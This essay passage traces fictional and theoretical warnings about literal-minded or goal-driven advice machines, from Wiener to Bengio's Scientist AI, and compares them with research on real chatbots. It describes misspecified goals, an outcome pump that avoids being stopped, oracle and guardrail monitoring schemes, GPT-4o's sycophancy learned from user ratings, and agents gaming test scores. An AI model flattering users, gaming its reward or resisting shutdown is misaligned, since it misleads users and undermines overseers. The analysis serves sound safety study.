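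The £1 million figure matters little here, because any value above about £44 would put the clock ahead. The wish therefore goes wrong because it leaves the son out altogether, not because his parents have priced him slightly too low. The price does matter when the risk is small. If a dangerous night shift paid £200 and had one chance in 10,000 of killing him, the machine would recommend it at £1 million and advise against it at £3 million. The calculation for the clock may also leave something out, since nobody has told the machine whose clock it is.

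### Why nobody stops the machine in time

Incomplete instructions are common and usually harmless, because people notice when something is going wrong and correct it. A passenger who asks for the station will speak up if the taxi heads for the wrong one. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article adapted from a lecture, Wiener (1960) warned that a machine can work so fast that its owner understands what it is doing only after it has finished. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output could be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

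The owner has to know that he should intervene, as well as be able to. Wiener compared an owner without this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. Each of the two tales shows one of these problems. The family with the paw can't see how the money is coming until it arrives, while the apprentice sees the water rising but can't stop it.

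Wiener's argument can take this form:

1. A person gives a machine a stated goal that leaves out something the person cares about.
2. The machine takes whichever route best achieves the stated goal, and that route destroys the thing left out.
3. The machine works too fast, or too much out of sight, for the person to step in.
4. The person therefore gets the stated goal at the cost of the intended one.

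Any one of the first three conditions is survivable alone. The second is the least certain, since the best route may happen to be harmless, as it would have been if selling the clock had been easier than killing the son. Wiener advised making sure that the purpose in the machine is the one we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Norbert Wiener changed his mind about learning machines. In the revised *Human Use of Human Beings*, he expected a machine that couldn't learn to be completely literal-minded, while one that could learn would be more like the genie that a fisherman lets out of a bottle in the *Arabian Nights*, with no obligation to decide as its owner would. By 1964 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. The two views are compatible if learning changes a machine's methods but not its goal. His *Science* article described an IBM program that could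 beat its programmer at checkers after some hours of play. Its strategies surprised people, but its goal was still to win at checkers.

Wiener applied the argument to war. A machine that learned from war games would pursue victory as the rules defined it, even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless somebody had written survival into the definition. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering using such machines to choose the moment for a nuclear attack. The machine would only advise, and an official would still press the button. But Wiener thought that people like to shift responsibility for a terrible decision, as firing squads do by including some blank cartridges, and that a machine with a reputation for objectivity would serve this purpose very well. He also had limited faith in failsafe devices, because engineers must know about a danger before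 they can design against it. They can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks because they already know that an explosion is possible.

### Genies after Wiener

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up the same tales in his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984, later revised). He expected programmers to stop spelling out procedures and instead convey what they intended through gestures and examples. He cited Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw to warn that people who leave the method to a servant may learn too late that the servant has misread the goal.

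Minsky added a difficulty missing from Wiener's examples. The father in Jacobs's story knows that he wants his son alive but doesn't say so. Minsky thought that people's goals are often unclear in themselves, so there may be no settled purpose to communicate. If a genie offered you three wishes, he asked, wouldn't your first be for it to tell you what you want most? That wish is a question, so the genie's most important job would be to answer it, as an oracle does. Minsky also wrote that a slight accident of design could lead a very powerful machine to put its goals ahead of ours.

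Minsky also brings computer fiction into the argument, mentioning Colossus, HAL and the robots of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which protect people from harming themselves. He uses them as shorthand and isn't particular about the details. In his account, HAL decides that people can't properly appreciate the mission, which fits the film reasonably well. In Clarke's novel, though, HAL breaks down because it was ordered to keep a secret, and a reader who remembers the novel would draw a different lesson about whom to blame.

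Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, replaced the genie with a mindless machine in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In the essay, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building that you can't enter, but you have an Outcome Pump, a time machine that keeps resetting time until the outcome you specify occurs. It can't take instructions in English, so you give it a photograph of your mother and set it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

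If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. If you insist that she survive, she may survive with terrible burns, and some ways of preventing the burns would kill other people. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and avoids futures in which you press it, so a burning beam falls on you as you reach for it. Unlike the machines Wiener feared, which are too fast to stop, the pump selects futures in which nobody stops it.

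One extra term was enough to fix the £200 wish because the machine had only three routes. The pump can bring about almost anything that physics allows, so if one route is banned, it uses another. The more widely a machine can search, the less its instructions can safely leave out. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore seems right for the pump but much too strong for a machine that chooses between three trains.

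The computer scientist Stuart Russell used King Midas for the same purpose in *Human Compatible* (2019). Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and lost his food, his drink and his daughter. Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed goals. He would build them to serve people's preferences but leave them uncertain what those preferences are, so that they have to learn from how people behave. Such a machine would have a reason to ask Midas whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too. It would also have a reason to let him switch it off, because his wanting to do so would be evidence that it had misunderstood him. Advice machines in fiction hardly ever ask what an answer is for, and Russell's proposal is the closest in this literature to a machine that would.

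### Would a capable machine know what we meant?

Critics have objected that these stories need a machine that is both brilliant and stupid. They argue that a machine clever enough to arrange a convincing factory accident must know that people who wish for £200 don't want it as compensation for their son's death. If it can't work that out, it won't be clever enough to do much harm.

The usual reply is that a machine can understand what people meant without caring about it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a machine that is given the goal of making people happy and puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. It may know that its programmers did not mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. MIRI's researchers compared this to evolution. People know that natural selection made sex pleasant because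 it leads to children, but they still use contraceptives.

This reply refutes the claim that intelligence alone guarantees good behaviour. It doesn't show that a real machine would behave badly, because that depends on how its makers build it. For years nobody had a machine that understood ordinary English well enough to test this.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked what had changed with GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released in March of that year. He agreed that MIRI's researchers had never expected a superintelligent machine to misunderstand human values. But he thought they had considered it difficult both to get a machine to care about human values and to write those values down in a form that a machine could use to judge any outcome about as well as an average person. In his view GPT-4 had come close to achieving the second,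 because anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good or bad, and get a reasonable answer. By contrast, a machine that understood human values only privately might lie about them or say nothing, so its understanding would be of no use to anyone else.

There is good evidence that people at MIRI once saw incomplete instructions to machines as a serious problem. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares showed Mickey Mouse as the apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia* and said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic." The first difficulty he listed was that Mickey's instruction to the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. In 2010, Yudkowsky had applauded a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that were so, machines that understood English would arrive too late to help people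 specify what they wanted. Another MIRI researcher, Rob Bensinger, later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected machines to handle language so well so early.

According to Barnett's summary, MIRI's researchers answered that the hard part had always been making a machine aim at anything in particular. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay saying that it concerned how much information it takes to describe human values, not what an AI could understand. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump, which understands nothing, isn't an AI. But the essay later discusses which genies are safe, and one reader who reviewed Barnett's post called Yudkowsky's denial implausible.

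A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his point more simply. He said that many AI safety writers around 2015 expected a general AI to pursue a fixed goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually do what their users mean.

He seems to be right about that, and it weakens the first step of Wiener's argument. If someone asks a language model whether the father would accept the money on those conditions, it can supply the term his wish left out. But the model judges a description, so it may pass a plan whose description doesn't mention the accident. A machine that searches for plans may also find ones that the model misjudges. If, to use invented figures again, the model wrongly gives top marks to one plan in a thousand, someone who submits a single plan will probably be safe, but a machine that tries 10,000 will find about ten disastrous plans with top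 marks. This exchange also doesn't settle whether a model that does what users mean on ordinary tasks cares about them in the sense that MIRI's researchers had in mind.

### Is a machine that only answers any safer?

If nobody can be sure that a machine cares what people intend, one response is to let it do less. In Bostrom's classification, an oracle does less than a genie, which does less than a sovereign, a machine that pursues broad aims without waiting for orders.

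The case for oracles is that a person decides what happens after the answer, and can decide to do nothing. Bostrom added that even an untrustworthy oracle would be useful for questions with answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it takes some work to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give 1,022,117, but it is easy to check that 1,009 and 1,013 do. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case for what he called tool AI. He compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car.

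But a driver can judge a route fairly well because he knows where he wants to go and will notice if the road ends in a river. Most answers people would want from a very powerful oracle are harder to judge. Nobody could check a plan for a national economy by hand, for example. Multivac sent Ben Manners to the lever just by printing a card. Wiener had recalled a similar idea from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines that can't act for themselves conquer humanity by using people as their organs.

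An oracle also doesn't restrain its owner. Bostrom thought a sufficiently powerful one could give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else, which is roughly what Dubarle expected of his governing machine.

Even a safe oracle might not remain one for long, because people who like its answers will want it to carry them out. Waiting for human approval takes time. A travel service that books the flight will take customers from one that only names it, and a general with ten minutes to respond to an attack will see little point in reading a long report. Passing an answer to another machine that acts on it also takes very little extra programming. The argument for oracles is still sound within limits, since a machine that can't act can't do harm without help. How much protection this gives depends on how often people reject its answers, which nobody can learn by studying the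 machine alone.

### Bengio's disinterested scientist

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) revived the oracle in a more careful form by proposing a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, it would give the probability that an answer is correct instead of a definite answer. The same article reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, described the ideal as a "pure knowledge machine" with no self and no goals.

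Unlike Russell, who wants machines to care more accurately, Bengio wants a machine that cares about nothing. Asimov's Herbie, who lied to people because he cared about them, suggests why this might be attractive. Someone who wants a true answer may do better with a machine that has no stake in how they react.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the non-profit that Bengio set up to build the Scientist AI, explains two main features of the design, the first of which is what the machine learns from text. Today's chatbots learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human motives with it. The Scientist AI would learn to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If it reads in a brochure that a pump is safe, it should take as fact only that the brochure contains this claim, then look for the best explanation, which might be that the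 pump is safe or that the maker wants to sell it.

The second feature is what LawZero calls consequence invariance. Training rewards the machine for explaining its data, never for what happens after someone hears an answer. Developers also train current chatbots on users' approval, which rewards flattery. The Scientist AI would get no reward for flattering anyone or for steering events to make its predictions come true.

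One difficulty is that a machine indifferent to consequences has no basis for choosing between two accurate forecasts, as with the bank whose fate depends on what is forecast for it. One answer in the 2025 proposal is to ask only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. The first prediction in Abe's *Inter Ice Age 4* is of this kind. Such questions remove the incentive to steer events, but the forecast may be wrong once people hear it.

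*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, formally argues that serious harm would require the machine to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Training doesn't push the machine toward such dishonesty, and the same constraints that make its answers accurate work against it, so under stated conditions the chance of producing a dangerous machine by accident is extremely small. This is a better reason for confidence than HAL's perfect record. But the argument comes from the people who want to build the machine, and the proof can't show that a real system, trained on a very large scale, would meet its conditions.

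The paper also acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of a system that acts. Bengio and his colleagues have a similar plan themselves, since one of the main uses they foresee is as a guardrail for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and separate controls decide whether to let the agent go ahead. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it watches, so it would have to keep up with every advance in agents.

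People will want machines to act, so this arrangement uses the oracle to determine when they shouldn't. This works only if someone has decided which harms to ask about and how much risk to tolerate. A guardrail that checked the £200 plan only for theft and fraud would have allowed the factory accident.

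## Which of the imagined failures have real AI advisers shown?

There is now enough research on real AI advisers to compare them with the fictional ones, but the evidence is uneven. It includes several randomized experiments, two reports by OpenAI on its own products, and one man's medical history. Most of it concerns models that have since been replaced, so the figures describe the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 better than the latest ones.

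### Harmful requests

Leinster's logics refused improper questions until Joe blocked their censor circuits. Present-day chatbots refuse mainly because their makers train them to, and until 2025 OpenAI trained its models either to answer a doubtful request in full or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this went wrong. The researchers asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the electrical details of a circuit that would set off a small pyrotechnic charge remotely. It answered when they worded the request like an engineering problem but refused when they began by asking how to light the charge, although both messages asked for the same information.

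Either message could come from a fireworks technician or a bomber. The model had only the wording to tell them apart, and a bomber can learn to write like a technician.

OpenAI's new method, which it used for GPT-5, judges the answer more than the person asking. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without the operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer. During training, each reply gets one score for helpfulness and another for safety, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the two multiplied together. With invented scores, three replies to the question about the circuit might compare like this:

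| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal that points to safety standards and the manufacturer's data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Adding the scores would give almost the same result for the full instructions, which would get 1.0, and the bare refusal, which would get 1.1. Multiplying them means no amount of helpfulness can make up for a plainly dangerous answer. GPT-5 gave the third kind of reply and also offered to draw up a list of questions for suppliers.

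On about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users, GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained a pair of models that differed only in their safety training, and had outside reviewers compare them without seeing OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated 90 per cent of replies safe from the model with the new safety training, against 87 per cent from the model with the old. They found the model with the new training more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other in 30 per cent. The new safety training therefore seems to have made refusals much more useful and answers only slightly safer. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, and another AI model did most of the grading.

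*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative to the refusal.

Leinster's technicians were losing because they censored one fact at a time. The test in OpenAI's policy is whether a whole reply would make it materially easier to do harm. That ought to catch a recipe for poisoned soup even if nobody had thought to restrict information about shoe polish, but it would be less useful against someone who asked for the parts of the recipe in separate conversations. The policy also still takes some account of the person asking, so someone who says he wants to blow up a building should be refused even information that the model would give to anyone else.

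If an AI adviser's refusals failed, the harm would depend partly on whether people could use its answers. In Leinster's story, a fourteen-year-old gets a design from his logic and is soon printing money. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether real novices could turn answers into results. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. The tasks, which used a harmless stand-in, modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

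Three of the five tasks were central to the work. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with chatbots and 19 per cent without, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with chatbots were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Among those who attended nearly every session, significantly more people with chatbots kept human cells alive and growing (80 per cent against 63). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that chatbots multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from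 0.74, which would be a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

Other limits could make the study overstate or understate the danger. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials, which would be a serious obstacle for a real poisoner. But they had four hours of training and used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that could happen.

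The models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any chatbot, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. Leinster left out this difficulty, since all his criminals can carry out their instructions. But Joe was good at finding methods that needed no skill, such as adding something to soup. The trial couldn't test whether the models could do the same, because the researchers had set the tasks.

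### Badly framed questions

Sheckley's visitors can't get anything out of a machine that knows everything, because they don't know what to ask. Patients have a milder version of this problem, since they know their symptoms but often don't know which ones matter.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports an Oxford-led trial in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they were considering. Three groups used a chatbot, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

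The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition when given the whole scenario and when it had to rely on what a participant told it.

| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

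In their final answers, participants in each of the three chatbot groups named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time. Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. On the more important question of what to do, the models alone were right 56.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants were right about 43 per cent of the time, with or without a chatbot.

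The relevant condition therefore got lost in two places: when participants described the problem, and when they chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions on participants' final lists, 39 per cent were relevant, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

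Sheckley's maxim that you must already know most of the answer to ask a question fits the second loss at least as well as the first. The participants could describe a headache, but they couldn't tell the right diagnosis from a wrong one when both appeared on the screen. A doctor makes up for this by asking questions and saying which possibility to worry about. Bean and colleagues think chatbots that advise patients will need the same skills.

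One participant held back some of the facts and later used them to check the model's suggestions, much as Croesus tested the oracles with his tortoise. The participant's test was better because it was about the same problem they wanted advice on.

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms, and people in real pain might describe theirs more or less carefully. The trial took place in 2024, and newer models would probably score higher on their own, but their users might not. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the people did. A company that tested its medical chatbot only on simulated patients would be too optimistic about how well it helps people.

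### A missing detail

The best-known medical case is much harder to interpret. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk reported it in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a man of sixty went to an emergency department in Seattle because he thought his neighbour had poisoned him. He was hallucinating, and thirsty but afraid to drink the water people offered him. His blood bromide level was roughly 230 times the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital, tried at one point to escape, and recovered.

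A man poisoned himself by using sodium bromide instead of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months. He had read that table salt was bad for him and decided to remove chloride from his diet. He said that he had consulted ChatGPT.

A man developed bromism (bromide poisoning) after seeking diet advice from ChatGPT. His doctors couldn't get the record of the conversation, so they couldn't see what he had asked, according to Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health*. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that, judging by the dates, he was using version 3.5 or 4.0. The case report, quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, says he had read on ChatGPT that chloride can be swapped with bromide, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning".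 The sentence doesn't make clear whether ChatGPT mentioned cleaning or the doctors were guessing that this was the intended use.

The exchange could have gone wrong in at least three ways. He may have asked what to put on his food and received a terrible answer. He may have asked what can replace chloride, without mentioning food, and received an answer that was true of cleaning products. Or the answer may have included a warning that he ignored. Many retellings assume the first. Live Science states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises headlines for sensationalising a less dramatic report.

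The doctors asked ChatGPT a similar question, and it offered bromide as a replacement without a health warning. This makes the man's account more believable, but the doctors didn't know his exact question, so they couldn't repeat it.

If he did leave out the food, his case closely resembles the stories in which a wish or an instruction omits something that seems too obvious to mention. Most pharmacists would ask a customer why he wanted to get rid of chloride. One case can't show how often chatbots make this mistake, and medical journals don't report on the people who asked about salt and got sensible advice.

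### Flattery

In Asimov's "Liar!", the robot Herbie flatters people because a safety rule forbids him to hurt them. ChatGPT also flattered its users for a few days in April 2025, in its case because people had rewarded it for pleasing them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company released it on 24 and 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported users' complaints that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

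One likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted to focusing "too much on short-term feedback", the same error that Herbie made.

The model learned to earn a thumbs-up, which is a stand-in for good advice, and this is also the error Wiener warned about. Similarly, AI agents sometimes find a way to raise their score on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure.

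Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so the company released it. Those users' approval should have counted for very little, because people usually like being flattered.

A few users may have been seriously harmed. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a patient who developed psychosis while using a chatbot, though they say it is unclear whether such cases are new illnesses or existing ones made worse. The evidence about other users is better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models thousands of requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what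 the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all the chosen posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how flattering answers affect them. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up to either endorse or question their behaviour. Those who talked to the flattering version were 25 per cent more convinced that they were right, and 10 per cent less willing to make amends, than those who talked to the other. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. When participants wrote letters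 to the person they had quarrelled with, 50 per cent of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

In another of the experiments, some participants were told that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who believed an AI had written it thought less of it, but it changed their judgement just as much. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often used words like "fair" and "honest" to describe a chatbot that was only agreeing with them. Susan Calvin, a robopsychologist, trusted Herbie for much the same reason.

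The experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes quarrels in the live conversations, so some of the participants who refused to apologise may have been right. Nobody checked what the participants did afterwards. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about when to apologise.

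Even so, this is the closest match between a story and a measured result. In "Liar!", the same robot tells each of two rivals, Bogert and Lanning, that he is right, and then they quarrel. Something similar could easily happen if two flatmates separately described a dispute to the same chatbot, although the researchers didn't test this. Stanford (2026) reports that Cheng also worries that people will lose the skills they need to handle difficult social situations. Forster had the same worry in 1909, and it is still unconfirmed.

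### What the stories mostly missed

The largest omission is hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement as fact. Machines in fiction also give false answers, but nearly always for a reason. Herbie wants to spare people's feelings, and in Clarke's novel Hal breaks down under contradictory orders. No such reason explains why the chatbots gave novices the wrong reagents, or why one in the Oxford trial gave a British participant part of an American telephone number and then recommended calling the Australian emergency services. Calvin could catch Herbie by working out what he was trying to achieve, but that method doesn't help with an error that serves no purpose.

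Swift's frame for producing random text is closer than most fictional computers to a language model that makes false statements. But his scribes had to search the output for a few words that made sense, while a language model's false statements usually make sense, which is why people believe them.

The omission has a practical reason. A story about the danger of true answers needs a machine that is always right, and Leinster's plot wouldn't work if half the poisons failed.

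Writers also failed to foresee how much an answer can depend on the wording of the question. In the Oxford trial, two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. o3 also answered the two messages about the pyrotechnic charge differently. In *2001*, it is alarming when two identical computers disagree, but nobody should be surprised when a chatbot's answers vary. OpenAI's researchers had each model answer every prompt four times and graded the answers separately. People who use chatbots for important decisions could similarly ask again in different words, which Don Carter never tried with his fortune-telling machine.

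Most fictional advisers, such as Multivac and the tank network, have no competitors, so a person who dislikes the answer has nowhere else to go. Ken Liu's "The Perfect Match" is a partial exception, because the founder of Centillion defends his company by saying that a worse one would replace it. Real advisers do have competitors, and Cheng and colleagues tested models from seven developers. Competition can help by giving people access to a second opinion, but not if the second model flatters them too. It may also make flattery worse. Cheng and colleagues point out that people prefer the models that flatter them, so a company that makes its chatbot more critical risks losing customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI did withdraw its update within days, which suggests that users will tolerate only so much flattery, or at least only so much obvious flattery.

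Real AI advisers have turned out to understand what people mean better than most writers expected. A present-day chatbot could probably make a reasonable guess at what the wife meant by the remark that Leinster's repairman thought no logic could explain. It would probably also see that his colleague in the workshop might be joking. Matthew Barnett made a similar point about the predictions of AI safety researchers.

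This ability also lets a machine flatter people well, a danger that could not have been foreseen from the stories about literal-minded machines. Flattering somebody well requires seeing past his words, which Herbie needed to read minds to do. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that he thinks he did something wrong and is told that he did what was right for him. The reply contradicts what he said but gives him what he wanted to hear. A literal-minded machine would have agreed that he had done wrong.

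### Which stories came closest?

Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" anticipated the most failures. He put the machine in ordinary homes, where people ask it about soup, money, marriage and murder. He had it refuse some requests on grounds of public policy, and showed why a list of forbidden facts would not be enough. Asimov's "Liar!" anticipated one failure more fully. It describes a machine that tells people what they want to hear and explains why they don't check, and the experiments now support Asimov on how readily people trust such a machine. Sheckley deserves some credit too, though his visitors have a different problem from the patients in the Oxford trial. The visitors lack the concepts they need, while the patients mostly lacked the questions a good doctor would have asked them. *Mrs. Davis*, whose app aims at customer satisfaction, fits the GPT-4o episode better than any of these stories,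 but it came out in 2023, when ChatGPT was already in wide use.

These judgements depend on hindsight, and leaving out the details that don't match real AI advisers could make the writers look like prophets. Leinster's logics never make a mistake, and they know of a chemical that kills only blondes. Asimov's robot reads minds, and a paradox destroys him. Sheckley's machine knows everything about the universe.

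Some predictions may also have come true by luck, because there were so many stories. Patricia Warrick's survey covered 225 about computers and robots. Suppose each contained one prediction about machine advice, with a 2 per cent chance of coming true by luck. The chance that at least one would come true is 1 − 0.98^225, or about 99 per cent, and on average four or five would. Readers would then remember those and call their authors far-sighted.

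A match also depends on how loosely someone describes the prediction. Asimov was right if he predicted only that machines would flatter people, but wrong, at least about GPT-4o, if he predicted that they would do so because a safety rule stopped them from hurting anyone's feelings. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because Herbie's makers would have had to rewrite the First Law, while OpenAI had to change what it rewarded.

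## Did the public come to see computers as the stories did?

The public came to see computers only partly as the stories did. Surveys from the 1960s onwards suggest that many people, like the writers, saw the computer as a machine that could think. But people also saw it as a useful tool, and their worries were mostly about jobs, privacy and being treated as a number. We can learn little from the early surveys about whether anyone would have taken a computer's advice.

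The evidence for the 1940s and 1950s is even weaker, since it consists mainly of newspapers, broadcasts and cartoons. These show what people read and watched, but we have to guess what they thought of it.

### Giant brains

The US Army showed ENIAC to reporters on 14 February 1946. The mathematician Arthur Burks announced that the machine would add 5,000 numbers and pressed a button. It finished in a second, before the reporters had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that took 30 seconds to reach its target. A person with a desk calculator needed about three days to do the same calculation.

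Many reporters compared ENIAC to a brain. Martin's *ENIAC* (1995), which draws on her 1993 study of press metaphors, examined the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. The headlines repeatedly called ENIAC a brain, a robot or a person, as well as a calculator or computer, and portrayed it as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. A Philadelphia paper claimed it thought faster than Einstein, and the *New York Post* remarked that it wouldn't look after the baby yet.

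Most of these headlines exaggerate the powers of a calculator and don't describe an adviser. A cartoon in the Philadelphia *Evening Bulletin* of 12 March 1946 comes closer. It shows government officials standing in front of ENIAC, waiting for it to solve a problem about prices and wages. Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", in which people consult computers at home, was in a magazine dated the same month, so newspaper readers and science fiction readers met the idea of consulting a computer at about the same time.

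Some scientists tried to correct this impression. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told a reporter that it spared people drudgery and did not replace original thought. When a school pupil wrote to him about doing algebra on a computer, he replied that the machine could do only arithmetic, so somebody had to work out the algebra first. Bigger machines, he said, would therefore make trained mathematicians more necessary. In Britain, the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, wrote to *The Times* to object to its headline "An Electronic Brain". The paper printed his letter, but the British press continued to call computers brains.

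Martin mainly blames the press, but scientists, officials and executives contributed too. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of ENIAC's successor compared its parts to neurons. A British government department announced its planned computer as an "automatic brain". IBM's president had insisted on a steel case with blinking lights for an earlier machine, the Mark I, to make it look futuristic. As late as 1961, the president of Remington Rand, the maker of UNIVAC, repeated a claim that one top American physicist with a large computer could outproduce 1,000 Russian engineers.

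Martin argues that the headlines shaped the public's view of computers for decades. They probably had some effect, because few readers had any other source of information about computers. But her clippings come from the papers of two computing pioneers, gathered for a court case, and may not be typical. She also has no survey of readers' views from before February 1946 or just after, so she can't measure how much the headlines changed those views.

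### The forecast that the engineers held back

Many Americans first saw a computer make a prediction on television, when CBS used UNIVAC to forecast the presidential election of November 1952. CBS did this partly because its director of news, Sig Mickelson, thought the novelty would attract viewers. He also thought they might find the machine forbidding, so CBS decided to treat it as a slightly comic colleague. The presenter Charles Collingwood asked it for a prediction on air and called it impolite when it didn't reply, though he was talking to a teletype machine and UNIVAC itself was in Philadelphia.

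At half past eight, with about 5 per cent of the vote counted, UNIVAC predicted a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower. The experts had expected a close race. UNIVAC's engineers assumed the forecast was wrong and held it back, and viewers didn't hear it until half past ten, after further calculations. The original forecast was within four electoral votes of the result. One of the engineers later admitted that some of them had trusted the Gallup Poll more than their own machine.

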